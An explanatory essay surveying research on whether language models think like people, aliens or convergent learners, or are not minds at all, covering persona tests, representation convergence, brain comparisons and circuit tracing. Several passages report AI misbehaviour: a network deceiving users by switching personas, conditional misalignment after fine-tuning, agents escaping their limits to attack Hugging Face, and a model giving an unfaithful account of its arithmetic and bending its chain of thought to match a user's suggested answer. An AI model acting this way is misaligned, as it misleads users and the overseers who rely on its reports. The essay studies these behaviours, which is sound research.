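On an intermediate view, a network might learn only a simple rule for choosing which character to play. Suppose it can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character lies. Switching by context does happen, and it doesn't require the network to have any aim of its own. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and good replies looked aligned in standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned coding.

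Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect an AI's aims to come mostly from the characters it simulates. Pretraining has already produced machinery for simulating people who pursue goals, and later training tends to adapt what exists, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They concede that goal-directed behaviour can also arise without a persona, since networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without any human games to imitate. They also acknowledge that much more reinforcement learning could reduce the character's influence on the AI's aims.

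The best place to look for aims other than the Assistant's is text in which the Assistant isn't speaking. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it continued with the closing lines of a data file in which such a sentence might appear, instead of writing a poem. This looks like plain prediction, and Marks and colleagues count it as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

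Another of their tests gave a different result. They wrote a message in which a user promises to request one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. In one version, heads means a dice problem and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The text breaks off just before the user reports how the coin landed, so the network has to predict the user's next word, not the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued this version with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the message, it consistently favoured the task that the Assistant prefers, while the pretrained network typically treated the coin as fair, as a purely neutral predictor would.

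*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on open models with 400 messages that balanced the order of the tasks and the sides of the coin. Pretrained models showed little or no bias. Most finished models favoured the harmless task, and larger models generally did so more strongly. In one family of models whose developers released every training stage, the bias appeared when training began to reward preferred chat replies. It did not appear in a parallel version in which that stage ranked the quality of reasoning instead.

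The bias also varies with the Assistant's character. In the six models Nguyen checked, the harmful tasks the Assistant most disliked tended to bias the coin most. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on reckless financial or sports advice reversed the bias, making it favour the harmful task, although nothing in that training suggested that users wanted harm.

Nguyen sees two ways to read this result. The Assistant's traits may affect how the network represents other speakers, while every aim still belongs to the Assistant character. Or post-training may have given the network as a whole some of the Assistant's preferences. Neither reading involves alien aims, at least for this preference, because the bias outside the Assistant's lines reflects the Assistant's own dislike of harmful work. To tell the two apart, Nguyen proposes running the coin test on models trained to play quite different characters,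 to see whether the bias changes with the character.

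## The case that capable learners converge

A third position in the debate holds that any learner good enough at predicting the world has to pick up its structure, such as the fact that dogs look like wolves and fires give off smoke. Capable learners would then end up with similar representations (the patterns of internal activity by which a network or a brain encodes things), however differently they started out. If an AI system resembles people, this may be partly because both learned about the same world, in addition to any influence from the text people wrote.

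### The platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known statement of this view is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same objects, and a network trained on either would come to represent the objects themselves.

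Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, every task a network has to perform rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a network with many tasks. A network might be able to tell dogs from buses using only colour and outline, but it would need more than that to predict what dogs eat. Second, larger networks can get closer to the best available representation, if there is one, whereas two small networks may miss it in different ways. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which rules out many complicated ones that would fit the same data.

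They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to judge whether two observations, *a* and *b*, occurred close together in time or came from random moments. It does best when the similarity between its representations of *a* and *b* equals, apart from a constant,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur close together. If tomatoes and basil turn up together five times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do, so a network trained on images and a network trained on sentences learn the same similarities.

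Real images and sentences don't always convey the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture what watching a total eclipse is like. Their argument also covers only systems that perform many tasks, since a program that only keeps a car in its lane may do better with shortcuts. And they admit that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

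The prediction does well for colour. In language models trained only on text, the distances between colours closely match how similar the colours look to people. Huh and colleagues got roughly the same arrangement by counting which colours occur together in photographs.

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a related idea on LessWrong, the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but hardly any of the detail about them affects anything far away. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarise almost everything that does. Wentworth conjectures that most of the world can be summarised in this way, and that the summaries are everyday concepts such as "tree" or "car". He also expects that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones. The conjecture is easier to believe for trees than for concepts such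 as fairness or politeness, which depend on human needs and institutions as well as on physics.

### Counting shared neighbours

A vision model and a language model may use different numbers of units, so researchers can't compare their activity directly. Huh and colleagues instead compare which things each network treats as similar. In a collection of captioned animal photographs, the vision model's two nearest photographs to the beagle might be the wolf and the fox, which have similar shapes. The language model's two nearest captions might be those for the wolf and the cat, since people often write about cats and dogs together. One neighbour out of two matches, so the beagle scores 0.5. The overlap between the two networks is the average score over the whole collection, with a maximum of 1.

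Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia, found the ten nearest neighbours of each image in a vision model and of each caption in a language model, and counted how many matched. More capable language models tended to overlap more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. On average, about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 of the ten expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the networks.

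### What survived the re-tests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the size of a network can inflate some measures of similarity. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of a collection, instead of only near neighbours, give positive scores even to unrelated representations. These scores rise with the width of the representations, which is how many numbers they use for each item. Depth adds to the problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks of 24 and 40 layers allow 960 comparisons, and the highest of 960 scores will tend to be higher by chance than the highest of 100. Since larger networks are usually wider and deeper, they could seem to converge when they have nothing in common.

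To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their images, then repeated the procedure, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to see how high the score *s* can get by luck. They then set a threshold *τ* near the top of the shuffled scores and calculated a corrected score of (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* was below *τ*. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

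The correction cut the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by a common metric of overall arrangement. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

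Neighbour overlap has a different weakness. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest match for a car may be some other vehicle, and both networks may pick it because there is nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. A vision model can then find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, whichever way it faces. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It fell much less between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models.

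When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions brought the representations closer, but the improvement stopped at about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't be the only reason for the gap. Koepke and colleagues compare the networks to animals that perceive only partly overlapping worlds because their senses differ, such as a bat that finds its way by echoes.

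Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the conclusions drawn from both re-tests are too strong. They show that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend. In one family of models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, but similarity between fixed layers still rose with the size of the language model. So they regard convergence in overall arrangement as an open question. They also point out that the ten nearest items among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. Koepke and colleagues could largely accept this, because they argue that a shared representation should pass the finer test too.

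There is also some doubt about whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer followed it when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suggest that Wikipedia's short, messy captions hid the trend. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a knowledge test and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions people wrote for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length.

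With good captions, the best pairs of vision and language models reached overlaps above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. But similarity wasn't significantly related to scores on a mathematics test. Herbst and colleagues also used collections of 1,024 items, so their result doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

A modest form of the hypothesis still holds. Networks trained separately on images and on text group things into similar broad categories, far more than chance would produce. The reason is less clear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the match may consist of spurious correlations.

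The shuffling test makes luck an unlikely explanation for the shared neighbours, but it can't separate the structure of the world from the structure that people impose on it. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth recording. Two networks could converge because both learned from a human view of the world. That would support the case for human-likeness, but not the claim that any capable learner would arrive at the same representations.

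### Comparing models with brains

Huh and colleagues also cite similarities between neural networks and brains, even though the two learn in very different ways. In a typical experiment on language, people read or listen to sentences while researchers record activity in the brain's language network, a set of regions mostly on the left side that respond much more to language than to music or arithmetic. The researchers also run the sentences through a language model and record its internal activity. They then find the weighted sum of the model's activity that best predicts brain activity at each recording site, and test the predictions on sentences they did not use to fit the weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity.

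Since brain recordings are noisy, researchers often divide this score by an estimate of how well other people's brain activity predicts the same person's. If the model's correlation is 0.2 and the estimate for other people is 0.4, the normalised score is 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the model predicts a person's recordings as well as other people's recordings do, but it wouldn't show that the model works like a brain, because a weighted sum can use anything in the model's activity that happens to vary with the brain's. Similarly, electricity use in a hot city can predict ice-cream sales because both rise with the temperature, even though the processes behind them are very different.

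When researchers use language models to predict brain activity, sentences from one passage may appear in both the fitting data and the test data, and the prediction can then exploit their shared context. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) examined recordings of people reading passages on 24 topics. When the researchers held out whole topics for testing, the trained models' scores fell by half.

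Untrained models, whose parameters are still random, scored about half as high as trained ones even on this harder test. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute much of the untrained models' success to combining information from several words. Even averaging the representations of the words in a passage gave better scores than using the last word alone. So a substantial part of a brain score can come from the text and the basic design of the network, without the model having learned anything about language.

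Training accounts for the rest of the match, and one experiment suggests that this part helps models handle language. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) altered models so that they matched brain recordings less well but could still predict text. These models did worse on linguistic tests than comparison models that had kept the match. Even so, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) claims only a partial correspondence with the brain's language network, since models also learn things outside ordinary human linguistic ability, such as predicting line breaks.

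### When models predict better than people

If capable learners converge and brains are among them, better models should match brains better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes using this prediction to test the platonic hypothesis. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the prediction holds only early in training. They followed eight models through training on about 300 billion tokens, and their match with the brain's language network peaked after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined.

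The models' match with the brain's language network rose early, as they learned grammar, then stopped improving even though their world knowledge and reasoning continued to improve long afterwards. Larger models weren't reliably more brain-like when the researchers compared the same number of features from each. Once models became better than people at predicting the next word, further improvement no longer came with a closer match to brain activity or reading behaviour.

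People read predictable words faster, so a model with human-like expectations should be able to predict how long readers spend on each word. According to Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, better language models used to predict reading times more accurately, but studies since about 2022 have found the opposite. The newer models predict upcoming words much better than readers do.

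Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch between models' predictions and human reading times to memory. A model that has stored the fact that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo will give "Tupelo" a high probability in a sentence about his birthplace, while many readers won't expect it. By the age of 12, an English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words, whereas Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. Models also have near-perfect access to earlier words in a text, so they can predict a repeated passage almost word for word. Several studies improved the fit to reading times by restricting this access, but Oh and Linzen also cite a 2025 experiment by Thamma and Heilbron in which human-like forgetting made the fit worse. They describe the evidence for their explanation as preliminary.

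The brain study and Oh and Linzen's own analysis of reading times both used Pythia, a family of open models that are weak by 2026 standards, so they don't show how the newest systems compare. The brain study also covered mainly the language network, so models might still be becoming more similar to other parts of the brain, such as those involved in reasoning.

Someone who believes in convergence could also reply that people are the weaker learners here. A reader who has forgotten where Presley was born has a less accurate picture of the world than the model does, and the hypothesis only says that capable learners converge. This reply saves the hypothesis, but it implies that once a system is better than people at some task, learning more about the world may make it less like them.

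### From similar representations to similar minds

Even if the stronger version is true and advanced AI will represent the world much as people do, it could still think differently. Similarly, a delivery driver and a burglar may use the same street map, but the driver might plan outwards from the nearest address while the burglar plans backwards from the escape route.

A person and a language model could reach the same interpretation of a sentence by different procedures. Most people stumble over "The old man the boat" because they first take "the old man" to be a person, then have to go back and read "man" as a verb. Language models have much less difficulty, and Oh and Linzen think this may be because models can keep several interpretations open at once. Koepke and colleagues also cite studies in which networks behaved alike although their representations differed. To find out which procedure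 a network uses, researchers have to trace the steps of its computation.

Learners with the same concepts can still have different motives, just as a driver and a burglar can know the same streets but want different things from them. If Wentworth is right, developers may find it easier to describe human values to an AI, because it will already have many of the concepts they need. But an AI can have a concept without acting on it, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue about kindness.

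The steering experiments on personas provide better evidence about motives than similarity scores do, because they tested how particular representations affect behaviour. A high similarity score shows that two networks group things in similar ways, but not which of those groupings affect either network's behaviour.

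## The case that language models are not minds

An AI would be thinking whether it thought as people do, thought like an alien, or represented the world as any capable learner would. Some researchers deny that language models think. In their view, asking whether a language model is human or alien makes no more sense than asking it of a library or a stock market, because none of them has a mind to classify. Something without a mind can still hold a great deal of human thought, as a library does, or surprise everyone who trades in it, as a stock market does. These researchers disagree about what a language model is instead, and therefore about what it can't do.

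### Form without meaning

The best-known argument comes from the linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Alexander Koller. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they argue that a system trained only on form, which is the text itself, can't learn meaning, even in principle. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate. Text contains the language but not the intent, so they conclude that no amount of text can teach the relation between them.

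Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the line and takes over one side of the conversation. It manages small talk well enough. But then the islander it is writing to says that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so Bender and Koller expect it to fail.

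The octopus story implies that systems trained on form should fail when a reply depends on what the words refer to. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, though they have read far more about bears than the octopus could have overheard. Research on what networks represent is more informative. In a 2024 study cited in Giorgio Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap*, Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the latitude and longitude of cities from the internal activity of Llama-2 models. This result, like the colour similarities that Huh and colleagues found in text-only models, suggests that text carries more information about the world than the octopus story implies.

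Bender and Koller could answer that an internal map is just more form unless something connects it to the actual cities. But they limited their claim to systems trained only to predict strings. Many leading models now also learn from images, and reinforcement learning rewards them for code that passes tests. Anyone extending the argument to these systems has to explain why this added training doesn't supply the missing connection.

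### A technology for using other people's knowledge

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, focus more on what people use models for than on meaning. They compare models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people benefit from what others know. For example, a baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less of it without knowing that a harvest failed abroad. The price summarises what many people know and leaves out nearly all the detail. On this view, a language model similarly summarises written culture. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's replies.

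Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and one of Farrell's co-authors, is blunter on his own site, where he calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025). Farrell and colleagues think people see a mind in a chatbot because stories have always used invented characters to pass on information. Marks and colleagues also compare the Assistant to a fictional character, but they think the character's traits explain what the system does, while Farrell and colleagues think the character is mostly a way of presenting information.

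They contrast all this with intelligent agents, which perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and come up with new goals. They make three predictions about language models:

- Models will keep making things up, because they have no conception of truth.
- They will be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new.
- Making them larger won't turn them into agents.

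Mathematics is a good test of the prediction about new situations. Gilestro describes a 2026 project in which Feng and colleagues ran an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think on 700 open conjectures from a database of Paul Erdős's problems. It produced five apparently new solutions that mathematicians confirmed. Feng's team also searched the agent's reasoning for signs that it had half-remembered a published proof. If the solutions are new, the agent can't simply have retrieved them. But Farrell and colleagues predicted only that models would be *least* accurate on new problems, and they also suggested that models might find patterns in human knowledge that no individual had noticed. Their prediction is therefore compatible with a good deal of success on new problems.

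The claim about agents is harder to defend. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, repeat that it is a "category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Yet in the attack on Hugging Face that Pachocki describes, OpenAI's agents escaped their limits and took actions outside their task, which library catalogues don't do. Farrell and colleagues can reply that developers had given these systems tools and much more training than text prediction, and that they always allowed that other kinds of AI could become agents. But advanced AI in 2026 largely consists of language models with tools and extra training, so a claim that excludes such systems applies to less and less of it.

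A better reply is that markets and bureaucracies also do harm that nobody intended, and people have long described them as agents too. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people still set its objectives. The term describes an agent booking a flight quite well, but it describes the attack less well because nobody had asked the agents to break into Hugging Face.

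### Completing patterns without forming beliefs

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes the most sweeping claims about what models lack. It divides human judgement into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to weighing values, and argues that a language model does something different at each. It claims, for example, that language models use correlations where people use causal models, and that they keep generating text where people would notice their own uncertainty.

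Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk. The model draws each new token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. They argue that true and false continuations are both just steps in this walk, so a conclusion is only the place where the walk stops.

A language model's output can accurately be described as a random walk, but much less follows from this than proponents of the description suggest. At any point in a conversation, a person also has some probability of saying each possible next word, so human speech is a random walk in the same sense. The important question is how the probabilities are produced. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of only ten tokens. No network could store a list of what follows each of them, so it has to compute the probabilities. That computation may or may not involve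 something like a belief, and the random-walk description is compatible with both.

Some of their specific claims can be tested, and several have done badly:

- **Truth.** They say that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. It told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on examples it hadn't seen. This doesn't show that the model uses the difference when it answers, but the difference is there.
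- **Uncertainty.** They say that models can't track how reliable they are, and that "I'm not sure" is only a form of words. But Gilestro cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models estimated the chance that their own answers were right, with reasonable accuracy that improved with size.
- **Models of the world.** They say that language models don't form any. In another 2022 study that Gilestro cites, Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that its activity encoded the state of the board. Othello is a tiny world with strict rules, so this refutes the general claim without showing that models understand causes in everyday life.

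Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that a language model can produce possible explanations for evidence, because human writing is full of them, but can't check them against reality. By contrast, a detective who finds footprints by a window and a laptop missing might think of a burglar, or of a friend who borrowed the laptop, and then look for evidence to decide between them. Floridi and colleagues add that connecting the model to other systems that do the checking "only proves the point".

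The argument holds for the network alone. But an agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the mistake is checking its work, as a chemist checks a guess with laboratory equipment. Gilestro separates the pretrained network from the assistant and from agents with tools and memory, and makes his strongest claims only about deployed systems such as these agents. The two sides therefore disagree partly because they have different systems in mind.

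### Models as decoys

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues worry more about how these systems affect the study of people. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they offer a mathematical proof that building human-like cognition is intractable, and conclude that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy". A wooden duck fools real ducks because it resembles them in the few respects that a passing duck notices, but a biologist couldn't use it to learn how ducks digest food. Likewise, they warn, cognitive scientists who treat language models as minds will get an impoverished picture of human thought.

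*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) describes language models as arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available. Both sides could be right, because a system can predict what people do without doing it the way they do. The decoy argument doesn't imply that models will fail any particular task, since a good decoy passes most of the tests people think of. Evidence that models and people use the same procedures would count against the argument more than any test score would.

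### What training goals and mistakes can show

*Understanding Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, argues that many sceptics make two mistakes. One is to assume that a simple training objective can produce only simple processing. Hussain and colleagues joke that by this logic people are "just next-child producers". Like Scott Alexander, they argue that the objective doesn't determine how the resulting system works inside.

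This is a good reply to anyone whose whole argument is that a model only predicts the next word. It doesn't show that prediction produces thought, and Hussain and colleagues admit that evolution may have had advantages, such as a richer environment and competition for resources. They also say they aren't criticising Bender and Koller, whose argument is about what the training data leaves out, not how simple the objective is.

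The other mistake is to treat thinking as all or nothing, and take one failure as proof that a model can't think. In a classic test of whether a child understands false beliefs, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child must say what that person thinks is inside. Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could pass this test but failed when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. He concluded that language models probably don't understand other minds. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared when the text spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see, so the models could often reason about the person's beliefs once they had that information.

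But if ability comes in degrees, neither one success nor one failure proves much. A model that has to be reminded that people can see into transparent bags understands the situation less well than most children do, even if it has some understanding of beliefs.

### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, thinks many sceptics assume from the start that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent. When it does something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, they call it imitation. He calls this mistake the mimicry trap, and finds it in older disputes too. In 1772, Boston printers refused to believe that Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, had written her own poems. Thomas Jefferson later conceded that religion had "produced" her, but said it could not produce a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, not the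 wrongs involved.

The trap can be put in terms of probability. Suppose a sceptic says that models lack some essence *E*, such as "real understanding", and let *D* be everything anyone could observe about a model's behaviour or internal workings. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*E* | *D*) / *P*(not *E* | *D*) = [*P*(*D* | *E*) / *P*(*D* | not *E*)] × [*P*(*E*) / *P*(not *E*)]

If *E* makes no difference to anything observable, the middle term equals 1 and the odds never change. A sceptic who starts 95% sure that models lack understanding will still be 95% sure after any experiment. To avoid this, Gilestro says, sceptics have to name in advance a test that would change their minds and that they would also accept for a person or an animal.

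Some arguments that language models are not minds could be shown to be wrong. Farrell and colleagues say what an agent does and see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do it. Van Rooij and Guest rely on a proof, which anyone can challenge by finding a flaw in it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make testable claims, but they also say that the divide between people and models will remain even if models' outputs are accurate and well calibrated, which is harder to disprove.

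Gilestro also objects to a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, in which six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with experts 85% to 97% of the time, while ordinary people did no better than chance, yet the study called the models' result an illusion of knowledge. He has a point that this judges models more harshly than people, but a model could score well just by having read what people say about each outlet. Testing models on invented news sites would help show whether they relied on this.

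People who believe machines have minds can also explain away evidence against their view. The persona theory risks doing this when it attributes a model's strange mistakes to the model playing a character badly.

### What would survive continued success

If models keep improving, they will keep doing things that people said they couldn't. Bender's argument could still hold as a claim about intention, because it defines meaning by what a speaker intends, and even a perfect score on every language test wouldn't show that a system intends anything. Experiments in which researchers change a model's internal aims and observe what it then writes would be more relevant, though people would still disagree about whether such aims count as intentions.

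Quattrociocchi and colleagues also warn of "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces judgement, so that people feel they know something without having weighed the evidence. This doesn't depend on models making mistakes, and better models could make it worse, since users who rarely catch an error have little reason to check. But the warning is about users, and it would apply equally to a machine that did form beliefs. Patients, for example, accept a doctor's diagnosis without checking it, even though doctors have minds.

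The cultural-technology view is the most likely to remain true as models become more capable, because it is partly about where a model's knowledge comes from and what people do with it. A model that solved every open problem in mathematics could still be drawing on centuries of other people's work and passing it on to new readers. But a reference librarian also does this and has a mind, so Farrell and colleagues could be right that models are a cultural technology and still be wrong that they are not minds.

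Their account of where the knowledge comes from could also become less accurate. Farrell and Shalizi point out that researchers with enough access to a model and its training text can trace its outputs to particular documents and their authors. But a program that learns Go entirely by playing against itself gives nobody access to other people's knowledge of Go, and reinforcement learning similarly trains language models partly on their own attempts. If a future model's best proofs came more from its own earlier attempts than from human writing, calling it a way of using other people's knowledge would leave out most of what it had learned.

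## Do models reach answers by human steps?

Researchers have to follow the computation inside the network to judge van Rooij and Guest's claim that language models are decoys. They have done this mostly for simple tasks so far, and some of the procedures they found look much more human than others.

### How researchers trace a computation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. A language model processes text in successive layers, each adding to the results of earlier ones. Individual units in these layers are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute network to reproduce much of the model's internal work using 30 million features, similar to those Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-4o. Researchers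 label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

A program then calculates how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others, and through them the answer, which gives a wiring diagram for a particular prompt. Because the diagram describes the substitute network, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap a group of features in Claude itself, much as in the steering experiments on personas, and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

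### Adding 36 and 59

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used this method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It found that the model works out the size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a "6 plus 9" feature, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. A third path estimated the size of the sum more precisely. The model answered 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

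When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model output 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model output 91, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path, which is better evidence that the two paths are separate.

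People use parts of this procedure too. Many have memorised that 6 and 9 make 15, and many estimate a total before working it out. But unlike a pupil using the school method, the model doesn't carry the 1, because it gets the tens digit from its estimate of the total.

The model also uses its "6 plus 9" feature where few people would notice any addition, such as in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. So the model has a general ability to add, and isn't just recalling sums from its training text.

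### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found an even less familiar method in a small network they trained from scratch for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network's only task was addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, but with 113 positions instead of 12. It received each number as a bare label, without digits or any indication of which numbers were neighbours, and trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right.

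By then the network was treating numbers as angles. It converted each number into a sine and a cosine, which together give a point on a circle, and combined them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

On an ordinary clock, an hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 5 becomes 150°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 150° are −0.87 and 0.5. The cosine of the sum of the two angles is therefore (0.5 × −0.87) − (−0.87 × 0.5) = 0. The sine is (−0.87 × −0.87) + (0.5 × 0.5), which is 1 apart from rounding. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, or three hours.

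With 113 positions, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart, so a single circle barely separates the right answer from the ones beside it. The network used five circles, on which adding 1 means moving 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions. For every possible answer *c*, it computed cos(*a* + *b* − *c*) on each circle and added the results. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, 1 from each circle, while the numbers on either side of it score about −2. The network's performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, and improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

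People don't add like this, but this network never saw any human text, so it can't show what language models do. Ameisen and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kantamneni and Tegmark that found signs of a related method in a language model. The model's activity encoded each number's size and its position on circles that wrap around every 2, 5, 10 or 100. Keeping only those parts preserved much of the model's ability to add. Ameisen and colleagues think their own diagrams largely show the same method, since a number's last digit is its position on a circle of ten. But some of the features they found, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit the circle description.

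These results partly support the view that capable learners converge. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network trained to generate images of the answers used the same trigonometric identities. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms. To the extent that networks converge here, they do so with each other, on a method that people don't use.

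### Explaining the answer afterwards

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to reproduce the many explanations of carrying in its training text, but training never required its explanations to match its own procedure.

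A chain of thought can mislead in the same way. In another experiment, a user suggested that the answer to a hard calculation was 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the result of the earlier steps. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written steps changed to match it. On a problem that required only the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

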